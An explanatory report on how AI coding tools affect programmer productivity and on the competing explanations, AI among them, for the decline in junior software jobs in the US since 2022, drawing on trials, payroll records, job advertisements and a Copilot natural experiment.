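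People still have to find and use software after it is released. From 2023 to early 2025, 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month, and in April 2026 about 100,000 did. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or people only have time for so many. Their data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, so iPhone apps may be a poor guide to the output of a programmer at a bank.

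### Why faster coding runs into a bottleneck

Writing code is only one part of a programmer's job. Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week and spends 30 percent of that time, or 12 hours, writing code. The other 28 hours go to finding out what users need, reading existing code, reviewing colleagues' changes, attending meetings and so on. If an agent makes the coding five times faster, it takes 2.4 hours, and the same week's work takes 30.4 hours, which is 24 percent less. In a full week, the programmer can then do 40 ÷ 30.4 ≈ 1.32 times as much, a gain of 32 percent.

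In general, if coding takes up a share s of the job and becomes k times faster, output per hour grows by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

Making the coding ten times faster instead of five raises the gain in output only from 32 to 37 percent. Even if the agent wrote perfect code instantly, the gain would be 43 percent, because the other 28 hours of work would remain. Economists call this kind of bottleneck the weak-link problem.

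The formula can also be used to check published figures. For a programmer who spends 30 percent of the week coding to get 26 percent more done, as in the Copilot trials, coding would have to become more than three times faster, which is a lot to expect from the autocomplete of 2022. Even the laboratory experiment with the web server, which used an easy task, found coding only about 2.3 times faster. So either the programmers in the Copilot trials spent well over 30 percent of their time coding, or pull requests overstate how much more they got done, or the true effect lies toward the lower end of the interval. All three could be partly true.

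Demirer and colleagues fitted a more elaborate version of this model to their autocomplete figures. In it, output at each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. Their best-fitting values imply that unlimited output from one stage would raise output at the next by at most about 59 percent if people there put in no more effort than before. They describe the model as highly stylized, so the 59 percent is an illustration rather than a forecast.

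The worked example assumes that the other 28 hours stay the same, but they may grow. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The firms' programmers produced more code, but much of that gain did not carry through to the firms' software output. If reviewing takes up 6 of the 28 hours and the extra code makes it take 50 percent longer, the week's work takes 33.4 hours and the gain falls from 32 to 20 percent.

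The bottleneck can also shift as AI takes over later steps. Autonomous agents already prepare whole pull requests, which is why they raised the number of pull requests much more than commits. Agents can also review code, and if firms came to trust those reviews, the 28 hours would shrink too. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the gap between code written and software released to narrow over time.

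With the agent, the programmer in the example spends about 2 hours a week on code and 28 on everything else. For a teenager, this may be the more important part of the example, because someone who has learned only routine programming knows how to do only the work that has nearly disappeared.

### Whether novices or experts gain more

The formula gives a reason to expect larger gains for beginners. A junior programmer with few meetings and no product decisions to make might spend 60 percent of the week coding. If an agent makes coding five times faster, that person's output rises by 92 percent, compared with 32 percent for the colleague who spends 30 percent of the week coding.

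Several studies find that novices gain most. In the Copilot trials, less experienced developers were more likely to use the tool and gained more from it. That finding rests on the Microsoft trial alone, because only Microsoft supplied data on seniority and length of service. Demirer and colleagues found that interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active quarter. But low activity doesn't always mean inexperience, since a veteran who codes only on the occasional weekend would also be in the least active quarter.

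Daniotti et al. (2026), in the journal *Science*, provide the most direct evidence for the opposite view. They trained a program to recognize Python functions written by AI and ran it on 30 million commits to public projects. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29 percent of new Python functions in the US. Going from no AI use to 29 percent was associated with 3.6 percent more commits per quarter. The gain was 6.2 percent for experienced developers but too small to distinguish from zero for people early in their careers, even though newcomers used AI for more of their code (37 percent, against 27 percent for the most experienced).

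The 3.6 percent is lower than the trial results partly because it is the gain from letting AI write 29 percent of one's functions, whereas the 26 percent from the Copilot trials is the gain from using the tool at all. Daniotti et al. converted the results of earlier experiments to the same 29 percent and got gains of between 6.0 and 15.7 percent. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the detector, which sometimes mistakes human code for AI code and the reverse, making any real effect look smaller. The study also covers only the period up to the end of 2024, before agents came into wide use.

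At Microsoft in 2026, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found the largest gains in output among junior engineers and senior managers. Engineers in their first year at the company gained a great deal, but new hires speed up in that year anyway as they learn their way around. Junior engineers were slightly less likely to try Copilot CLI. One developer told the researchers that juniors, who "don't know what they don't know", might not be able to use agents as well as seniors do.

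The setting probably explains a good part of the disagreement. A junior employee at Microsoft gets tasks that a senior colleague has already broken down, and a reviewer who catches mistakes. A newcomer to an open-source project often has neither, and has to judge alone whether the AI's code is right. Daniotti et al. similarly suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its errors. The change from autocomplete to agents may matter too. Autocomplete offers a line or two that a beginner can check, while an agent returns a finished change across several files, which takes more knowledge to check. But juniors at Microsoft gained a lot from agents, which is a reason not to put too much weight on this explanation.

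Even where novices gain more in percentage terms, they may not be better value to an employer. Suppose a junior finishes two changes a week and a senior finishes five. If AI raises the junior's output by 40 percent and the senior's by 20 percent, the junior adds 0.8 of a change and the senior adds one. Someone, usually the senior, must also review the junior's extra changes. A trial that counts pull requests includes the junior's gain but not the senior's added review time, and none of the studies that compare juniors with seniors subtract that time. Whether firms respond to these gains by hiring fewer juniors depends on how much more software they want.

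The evidence so far doesn't show that AI consistently favors either beginners or experienced programmers. It does suggest that beginners gain most from AI in jobs where other people define the tasks and check the results. Most juniors used to get such jobs, but fewer do now. Learners without one have to be able to check the results themselves.

### What would settle the size of the gain

More studies of the same kind wouldn't help much, because their results are hard to combine. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a systematic review from October, covered 45 papers on coding assistants. The papers used 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it, with about five in a typical paper. Even for the time to finish a task, some researchers reported minutes, some reported a percentage change, and others asked developers whether they felt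 faster. Wittig and colleagues concluded that one can usually compare the direction of two results but not their size.

Whether results favor AI also depends on the measure used. About 71 percent of the results based on developers' own perceptions were positive, compared with 55 percent of those based on objective measures. This gap is about what one would expect from METR's first trial.

The obvious solution, a large randomized trial comparing agents with no AI, may no longer be possible. Microsoft had to end its Copilot trial early in 2023 because programmers in the comparison group kept asking for the tool, and METR had the same problem, more severely, in late 2025. METR has since considered shorter and better-paid trials, and trials that assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. The second design would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more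 might refuse to take part.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, gets around the refusals by giving everybody AI. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. That is a large difference between two models released in the same year, and it seems at odds with Hua's finding that losing Fable 5 made no visible difference to people's pull requests.

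The two results can both be right. Making a program faster has no natural end, so a stronger model can always find more to do. Much everyday programming consists of tasks that the older model could already finish, and Hua thinks this is the main reason that better models didn't show up in merged work. If so, someone with hard, open-ended problems gains far more from each new model than someone with routine ones. But METR's pilot used one task and left out review, so the 1.8 can't be applied to a whole job.

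A convincing study would apply the pilot's design to real teams. It would randomly assign some teams to the newest agents and others to last year's, so that nobody has to give up AI. It would need to run for a year or so, long enough for bugs to surface, and it would count software that people actually use. It would also record the hours seniors spend reviewing and explaining and the hours juniors spend coding, and report the results for each group separately. Most of the records already exist. Chen and Stratton's data combine coding activity, task lists and calendar entries from hundreds of firms, which should be enough to work out who spends the extra time when a junior's output goes up.

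## The fall in junior software jobs and the rival explanations

American firms have employed fewer junior programmers since late 2022. AI coding tools may have reduced the need for beginners by letting programmers get more done. But at about the same time, interest rates rose, technology firms ended a hiring spree, a new tax rule made software more expensive to develop, and many programmers kept working from home after the pandemic. Any of these could have cut junior hiring by itself.

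### How large the fall is

The 19 percent employment gap between young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. The August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and divides them into five groups. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants and receptionists.

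Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were then 89 in the exposed groups and 110 in the others, a gap of 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. About half of the gap comes from jobs lost in the exposed occupations, and the other half from growth they missed. By contrast, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10 percent.

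ADP Research reported that in July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was 20 percent below its late-2022 peak. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying* (2026) gives nearly the same figure but counts the fall from 2024, which would make it much steeper. The ADP starting point is probably the right one. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, last updated on October 21, 2026, still shows large declines for the youngest developers and now shows modest ones for the next-youngest groups, although employment of those aged 26 to 30 was holding steady in July 2025. Some of this spread to older groups is to be expected, since someone not hired at 23 in 2023 is missing from the 26-to-30 group in 2026.

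The gap comes from hiring. Separations, whether workers quit or are dismissed, have become rarer at all ages since 2022. Among young workers, they fell at least as much in exposed jobs as elsewhere. They should have fallen less there if firms were replacing the young staff they already had. Firms adjusted much more by hiring fewer people than by lowering base pay.

Any cut in hiring shows up first among the youngest workers. About a quarter of the people aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year, and mostly new hires replace them, whereas the group aged 35 to 40 refills as colleagues turn 35. Suppose a firm hires everyone at 22 and nobody quits. If it hires 10, 15, 22 and 29 percent fewer people than usual in four successive years, it ends up with 19 percent fewer workers aged 22 to 25, but someone applying in the fourth year finds 29 percent fewer openings. So while the number of young workers is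 still falling, the drop probably understates how much harder it has become to get a first job.

### How far to trust the payroll figure

Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that they can't show what AI caused. They also list several weaknesses in their evidence, some of which matter more for software than others do.

Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain and were complete by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 took the most exposed jobs below their relative position before the pandemic, so the end of the pandemic boom can't explain them.

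Exposed occupations also employ far more graduates. When the researchers allow for this, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 points to 9 and becomes only borderline statistically significant. Allowing for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which chance could explain. Allowing for education gives a better estimate if graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as schooling they missed during the pandemic. But if they are struggling because their jobs rely on textbook knowledge that AI now supplies, it removes part of AI's real effect.

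The gap between the most and least exposed young workers is also much larger in the payroll records than in national data. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll records and 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. This difference is less worrying for software, because the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points, in professional, information and financial services, where many programmers work. They disagree mainly in education, health care and public administration.

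ADP has no job title for about 30 percent of the workers, so the researchers fill the gaps from each person's earlier or later records where they can. With the gaps filled, young workers' employment in the most exposed group is down 12 percent since November 2022, compared with 8 percent if they are left unfilled. The firms in the data are also larger than average, so the records could miss beginners who now start at small new companies.

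Studies of the whole workforce have found much less. *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, reports that the Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment in the government's monthly household survey. A follow-up that controlled for other differences between occupations found none. This is strong evidence against mass displacement but weak evidence about beginners, because they are a small share of workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4 percent of the payroll sample, and a little over half of them, or about 4 percent of the sample, were in the two most exposed groups. A 19 percent shortfall among that 4 percent lowers total employment by less than 1 percent, which a study of all ages could easily miss.

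The results in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) are harder to reconcile because they cover young graduates directly. Unemployment among recent graduates in June to August 2026 did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the result. However, unemployment is a blunt measure of what happens to programmers, because a computer science graduate who ends up selling insurance counts as employed despite losing most of the payoff from learning to program.

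### What job advertisements add

In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) studied only software jobs. They used a near-complete collection of American online job advertisements to compare those for software developers in the year before ChatGPT's release with those in the year after. They classed an advertisement as junior if it called for three years' experience or less, and as senior if it called for four or more.

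Junior and senior vacancies both fell as the industry cooled, so a count of junior ones alone would not show how much of their fall was specific to beginners. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in another group. For example, if junior vacancies fall from 100 to 60 while senior ones fall from 100 to 70, junior vacancies have fallen by about 14 percent relative to senior ones, because 60 ÷ 70 is 0.86. The researchers estimated an actual relative fall of 14 to 15 percent, with about 20 percent at the biggest employers and about 13 percent at the rest.

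Westby and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in other occupations. Relative to senior vacancies, junior vacancies fell 11 to 13 percent further in software than in other computing and mathematical jobs. Mechanical engineering, which requires similar degrees but more hands-on work, showed no clear break in the balance between junior and senior vacancies.

Employers also raised their requirements. The average software vacancy asked for 5.30 years' experience in the third quarter of 2022 and 5.64 a year later, an increase of about four months. Such an average can rise because employers advertise more senior titles or because they want more experience for the same title. To tell these apart, Westby and colleagues worked out what the average would have been if the mix of titles had not changed. Nearly the whole increase remained, which means that an employer advertising for a "software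 engineer" in late 2023 typically wanted more experience than one using the same title in 2022. (In the junior vacancies that were left, employers gave more weight to problem solving and communication, and not to AI skills.)

Westby and colleagues attribute these changes to generative AI, but other causes could explain them about as well. The comparison with mechanical engineers rules out a general slump in junior technical hiring, but it doesn't rule out causes specific to software, because mechanical engineers had no similar hiring boom and can do less of their work from home. Higher experience requirements could also have another cause, since earlier research found that employers ask for more whenever applicants are plentiful.

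The timing is the biggest problem. The estimate covers the 12 months after ChatGPT's release, when AI could solve very few real software problems and coding agents were not yet widely used. Westby and colleagues also note that junior vacancies began to fall relative to senior ones in every industry from mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT existed. Some firms may have hired less because they expected AI to improve, but it's unlikely that many did so that early.

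### Interest rates and the wider slowdown

Timing is also the best argument for blaming interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. *What is really happening to jobs*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites two papers, one by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall between those two dates.

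The wider job market supports the rival explanations. According to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures in the same brief, 5.6 percent of recent graduates were unemployed in early 2026, 1.6 points more than three years earlier. But the job market has weakened for nearly everyone. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Firms have been hiring and dismissing few people, which is hardest on those who don't have a job yet.

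In February, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied to the interest-rate argument in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. Using existing estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates, they found that AI-exposed occupations tend to react less than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. In the August revision, adjusting for this sensitivity narrowed the gap for young workers only from 17.9 to 17.8 points.

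The reply is weaker for software than for the economy as a whole. The sensitivity estimates come from before 2020, mostly reflect industries that make goods, and don't treat young workers separately. Higher interest rates may have hurt software mainly by reducing the cheap venture capital that paid for startups' programmers, an effect these estimates would largely miss.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that forces other than AI explain at least part of the fall in young workers' employment before 2024. They compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm in the same month, which removes anything that affects the whole firm, such as a funding squeeze. On that comparison, the decline among young workers becomes significant only in 2024. The November version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) put the within-firm decline at 16 percent. In the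 August revision, after improvements to the data, such estimates depended more on how the researchers set them up, so the 2024 date is less secure than it first seemed.

A general hiring freeze could still hurt exposed occupations more than others, because exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. But the researchers found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. General economic conditions probably explain a good part of the fall in 2022 and 2023, but it is hard to see how they could still be widening the gap in 2026, long after interest rates peaked.

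### Over-hiring and the tax rule

The over-hiring explanation is that firms hired too many people in the boom of 2021 and early 2022. A firm that hired three years' worth of beginners in one year would hire few in the next two, then go back to normal. Software vacancies did peak in 2022, and heavy layoffs followed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by excluding technology firms, which shrinks the gap among young workers from 19.3 points to 16.6, and by excluding computer occupations, which barely changes it, at 19.0. This is good evidence that the technology bust didn't cause the fall among young accountants or customer-service staff. It shows very little about programmers, because the test leaves them out.

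How long the fall has lasted is better evidence about programmers. Someone who was 22 in 2021 was 27 in 2026, so the people hired in the boom have moved out of the youngest group. Firms have had years to start refilling that group, but many haven't. A firm with too many 27-year-old engineers might still put off hiring beginners, but this should be getting less common each year, while the gap has grown.

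A US tax change affected software companies at about the same time. Until 2022 American firms could deduct research costs, including most of what they paid programmers to develop software, in the year they spent the money. From 2022 they had to spread the deduction over five years, or fifteen for work done abroad. Under the old rule, a startup that earned $1 million and paid its programmers $1 million had no profit to tax. Under the new one, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed 21 percent tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000, which it might not have had.

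The rule probably hurt some small firms, but it doesn't explain well why junior jobs in particular fell. It raised the cost of senior programmers at least as much as that of juniors. It should also have hurt small firms most, yet the largest employers cut junior vacancies most. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States, but the gap for young workers kept growing, from 15 to 19 percent. Firms may take time to respond to a tax cut, so a later recovery could still change this assessment.

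### Remote work and offshoring

Remote work is the strongest rival explanation to AI. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found, like others, that the junior share of hiring fell in AI-exposed jobs, but also that these jobs' suitability for remote work could explain the pattern. That fits David Deming's suspicion that beginners are harder to train remotely.

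Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered with three checks. When they controlled for remote work with Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap for young workers fell only from 17.9 points to 15.2. They also found that, among jobs people can't easily do from home, employment of young workers grew more slowly in those exposed to AI, such as bank teller and receptionist. They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and ran it on the payroll records, where AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Payroll records are more reliable about who works where, but they cover only one company's clients. Online profiles cover more firms but depend on what people choose to post.

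None of these checks can show whether AI or remote work is holding back young programmers, whose work is both highly exposed to AI and very easy to do from home. The gap among on-site jobs suggests that AI exposure matters even where remote work can't be the cause. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to how suitable occupations were for remote work. The two causes may also reinforce each other, since earlier research suggests firms that moved to remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

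Remote work makes offshoring easier, because a firm that has learned to manage a junior programmer in another state can manage one in another country, often for much lower pay. There is little evidence on how much this has happened, partly because American payroll records don't show whether a job moved to Bangalore or disappeared. The gap also appears in jobs that people must do on site, which counts against offshoring as a general explanation but doesn't rule it out for software. Tax rules slightly discourage offshoring, because firms still have to deduct foreign research costs over fifteen years.

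### Evidence from Denmark

Data from a country with different tax laws and a different payroll system can rule out some of these explanations. *AI Economic Indicators* reports that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, with young workers in exposed jobs faring worse. SIEPR also cites a British study that found negative effects on young workers in exposed jobs. An American tax rule or a peculiarity of ADP's clients can't explain the Danish decline, but higher interest rates and remote work can, because Denmark had both.

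The Danish results also fit poorly with the AI explanation. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were causing the decline, it should be larger at firms that promoted the tools. Their measure may be too crude to detect an effect, because employees use chatbots whether or not their employer encourages them, and a firm can stop hiring because it expects AI to improve. In the US, by contrast, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. The two studies measure adoption differently, which may fully explain why their results differ.

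### Reasons to suspect AI

The best evidence that AI contributed to the fall is that the fall depends on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether people in each occupation hand whole tasks to its model Claude or use it to help with their own work, for example by asking for feedback. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. A typical difference between occupations in that kind of use (one standard deviation) went with about 10 percent lower employment for 22- to 25-year-olds, and the relationship faded with age. Using AI as a helper had no such relationship for the young, and went with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. Interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

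Differences between states support the same conclusion. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19 percent in the states with the highest Claude use per worker, and fell least in the states with the lowest. This evidence is weaker, because heavy users of Claude probably cluster in states with many technology firms and remote workers.

The most plausible account for software is that other causes started the fall in junior jobs and AI has kept it going. In 2022 and 2023, AI tools were too weak to replace many beginners, while interest rates, over-hiring and the tax rule were all reducing junior jobs. From 2024 those pressures eased while the tools improved quickly, and junior jobs did not come back. Nobody can yet say how much of the fall is due to AI. Even the 8 to 18 points that remain in the payroll data after adjustments could be partly due to causes the researchers didn't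 measure.

Of all these causes, only remote work, offshoring and AI are likely still to matter when today's fifteen-year-olds start work.

### Software vacancies in autumn 2026

Demand for programmers has recovered somewhat. Tech Times UK reported in October, citing data from the job site Indeed, that American software vacancies had risen by almost 15 percent since late February 2025, while vacancies in general had fallen by 7 percent. Software vacancies were still about 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level. Autonomous coding agents came into wide use during this period, so better agents have not meant fewer openings for programmers overall.

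Senior jobs made up 71 percent of the growth in software vacancies between May 2025 and May 2026, and all other levels, from internships to mid-career jobs, made up 29 percent. Jobs with AI in the title, some of them senior, made up 37 percent. Growth shares alone can't show whether junior vacancies are falling behind or just growing from a small base. If senior jobs already made up 70 percent of software vacancies in May 2025, the mix hardly changed.

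If the fall in junior jobs were purely cyclical, those jobs should return along with demand, so a recovery that mostly reaches senior people still counts against that explanation. It doesn't rule it out, because cautious firms might hire experienced staff first and beginners a year or two later. If so, junior vacancies should pick up in 2027.

### What data would separate the causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the ideal data set as frequently updated records of the age and occupation of every worker in the country. For software, the records would also have to show which firms use coding agents and how heavily, which teams work remotely, and how many programmers each firm employs abroad. Researchers can't currently match ADP's records with information on AI use, because ADP removes the firms' identities before sharing the data.

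With such records, the explanations would make different predictions.

| Cause | What the records should show if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Interest rates | Junior hiring recovers as rates fall, soonest at firms that depend on outside funding |
| Over-hiring | Firms that grew most in 2021 cut junior hiring most and resume once their staff numbers are back on trend |
| Tax rule | Junior hiring recovers in the US after mid-2025, mainly at small firms |
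| Remote work | Junior hiring falls most in remote teams and recovers at firms that return to the office |
| Offshoring | The firms that hire fewer American juniors hire more abroad |
| AI | Junior hiring falls after a team takes up agents, by more where it uses them heavily, and keeps falling as the tools improve |

Even then, firms that adopt agents early differ from those that wait. They may be richer, more technical or already planning to cut costs, and any of these could affect whom they hire. The clearest evidence would come from a large employer that introduced agents team by team in random order and recorded whom each team hired over the following two or three years. Companies often introduce software in stages anyway, so randomizing the order would take little extra effort. But few would want to publish the result if the teams with agents stopped hiring beginners.

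## What happens to hiring when a firm adopts a coding assistant

Without a trial that introduces agents in random order, the next best evidence comes from comparing firms that bought an AI coding tool at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Raymond and Dillon (2026) compared more than 5,000 large firms this way in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. They estimate that GitHub Copilot cut hiring of junior software engineers by about 40 percent at firms that bought it because a scheduled meeting made buying easier. The estimate is very uncertain, and another study found that firms with Copilot were more likely to hire beginners.

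### Three ways a faster programmer changes headcount

In economic theory, a firm whose programmers become faster could end up employing either more or fewer of them. Each programmer gets more done, so a given amount of software takes fewer people. But software also becomes cheaper to make, so customers may want more of it. Work can also move between people, for example when a senior engineer uses an AI tool to do what they used to hand to a junior.

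Suppose a firm has 100 programmers who each build 10 features a year, or 1,000 altogether. An AI tool raises everyone's output by 25 percent, to 12.5 features, so the firm can now build the same 1,000 features with 80 programmers. But each feature costs 20 percent less in wages, and if the firm cuts its price to match, customers will probably order more. The number of programmers the firm needs depends on how much orders increase.

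| Extra features ordered | Features per year | Programmers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 |
| 10 percent | 1,100 | 88 |
| 25 percent | 1,250 | 100 |
| 50 percent | 1,500 | 120 |

The same 25 percent productivity gain can eliminate 20 jobs or create 20, depending on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total amount whatever the price, and the firm needs as many programmers as before. It needs more programmers above 1 and fewer below 1.

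In practice, customers have to respond more strongly than that, because wages are only part of what software costs. If wages make up 60 percent of the cost, the price falls by 12 percent instead of 20. Customers would still have to order 25 percent more features to keep all 100 programmers busy, but the smaller price cut gives them less reason to. The response probably varies a lot between firms. A startup with a long list of features it can't afford will build more of them as they get cheaper, while a bank has little reason to want 50 percent more payroll software.

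The saving can be much larger than 20 percent where AI does a task by itself. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) estimates that the firms most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labor with about three cents of AI spending. According to the paper, total employment won't necessarily fall as a result, since firms may also need more people to set up and run AI systems.

A firm can also change its mix of junior and senior programmers without changing the total. Suppose customers order exactly 25 percent more features, so the firm still needs 100 programmers, and that it used to employ 50 juniors and 50 seniors. If the seniors take over a fifth of the juniors' work, the firm needs 40 juniors and 60 seniors.

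Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, offer an explanation for why juniors lose out even though several experiments found that beginners gain most from AI. An experiment gives everyone the same task and measures how much faster they finish it, so it can't show whether a firm would stop giving that task to people. In their model, juniors do the simpler tasks, and AI takes over the simplest of these. It also speeds juniors up on the tasks they keep, so the firm needs fewer juniors for those as well. The only effect in juniors' favor is that AI may enable them to do some tasks that used to require a senior.

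Suppose a junior spends the week on ten tasks of equal length. AI takes over four of them and makes the junior 25 percent faster at the other six. Those six now take as long as 4.8 tasks did before, so the firm needs less than half as much junior labor. An experiment on the six remaining tasks would still correctly show that AI makes juniors more productive.

### Why comparing adopters with other firms misleads

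Raymond and Dillon used their own data to compare firms that adopted Copilot with firms that didn't, and got contradictory results. After adoption, firms' technical headcount was about 1.8 percent higher than the comparison predicted, which suggests that AI creates jobs, but their hiring of technical workers was about 5 percent lower, which suggests the opposite.

Both results come largely from the boom that preceded Copilot. Firms that later bought Copilot had hired unusually fast in 2021 and slowed down sharply during 2022. Headcount was higher in 2023 because the people hired in the boom were still there, and hiring was lower because of the slowdown. A firm that hired 300 programmers in 2021 and 150 in 2023, and lost few in between, ends up with more programmers and lower hiring whether or not it bought Copilot.

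The adopters also differed from other firms before Copilot existed. They were larger, averaging about 10,800 employees compared with 4,200 at firms that never adopted it. They also grew faster between September 2021 and September 2022, by 10.5 percent compared with 5.4 percent. At the firms that never adopted Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell by a third, from 2.7 percent of staff in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024.

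### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control sorts people or firms almost as chance would. Raymond and Dillon found one in the way big companies buy software. Programmers at these companies can't install an AI tool until lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers approve it. Getting all of them to consider a new product takes effort, so firms tend to do it when these people are meeting anyway.

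All 5,414 firms in the study were already paying GitHub to store and manage their code. Their contracts included regular reviews, typically once a year, at which the purchasing team met GitHub's sales staff. GitHub launched Copilot for companies in January 2023, so a firm with a review scheduled for February 2023 had an easy opportunity to buy it nine months before a firm with a review in November. The researchers used the review dates GitHub had set as of December 2022, before Copilot was on sale to companies.

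They then compared firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for theirs in the same month. A rise in interest rates or a slump in the technology sector would affect both groups, so its effect should largely cancel out.

This comparison works only if the reviews affected when firms bought Copilot. Among firms that didn't have it yet, about 4 percent bought it in each of the months leading up to their review, and the share jumped in the month of the review. After four quarters, firms that had been reviewed were 21.5 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than those still waiting.

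The comparison also depends on the early and late groups being alike. Before the launch, they had similar hiring rates, shares of junior staff and mixes of industries, but the early firms were somewhat larger because GitHub's sales staff, who earned commission, had originally signed up the biggest customers early in the year. Allowing larger and smaller firms to follow different trends barely changed the results.

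The firms had an average of 8,284 employees and an average age of 47 years, and together they account for about 38 percent of American programming jobs. The hiring data cover January 2021 to June 2025 and come from Revelio Labs, which assembles work histories from online profiles, mostly on LinkedIn. Raymond is at MIT and Dillon is at Microsoft Research. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub supplied the records of who bought Copilot and when. It isn't obvious which result would suit Microsoft, since evidence that Copilot lets customers hire fewer people would help sell it to executives but make it harder to defend in public.

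### From a 7 percent fall to a 29 percent fall

A year after a review, the average firm was hiring about 7 percent fewer technical workers per quarter than firms still waiting for one. Only about one firm in five had Copilot because of the review, so Raymond and Dillon scaled up the difference to estimate the fall at those firms, as researchers did in the Copilot trials that measured output. This assumes that reviews didn't affect hiring at the other firms, which either had Copilot already or still didn't want it.

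The researchers measure hiring in logarithms, so the calculation is a division followed by a conversion back to percentages:

−0.073 ÷ 0.215 ≈ −0.340

e^(−0.340) ≈ 0.71

Firms that adopted a coding assistant because of the reviews hired about 29 percent fewer people than they otherwise would have. From a starting level of about 55 technical hires per firm per quarter, a drop of that size leaves about 39.

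The scaling also multiplies the error. The interval around the estimated 29 percent fall runs from a fall of 61 percent to a rise of 9 percent, so the quarterly figures alone don't rule out that Copilot had no effect. Monthly data give a fall of 34 percent, and in those data the drop in hiring after a review, before any scaling, is distinguishable from zero. In July, Raymond and Dillon presented slides with an estimate of 36 percent. All three estimates show a fall, but they come from nearly the same data, so their agreement is weak confirmation. A moderate fall in hiring looks more likely than not, but its size is uncertain within a wide range.

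Firms adjusted by hiring less. Departures, whether people quit or were dismissed, didn't clearly change. Total technical headcount was only 1.6 percent lower a year after a review, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A small change is expected, because the average firm had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month. Hiring 7.6 percent fewer people each month, as estimated, means about 16 fewer hires in a year, or 2 percent of the firm's technical staff. A study that looked only at headcount over one year would probably miss the drop in hiring, though people applying for a first job would have noticed it.

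Technical job openings also fell, by about 14 percent, although this estimate is only borderline significant. The remaining openings took no longer to fill, which suggests that firms wanted fewer people, not that they struggled to find them.

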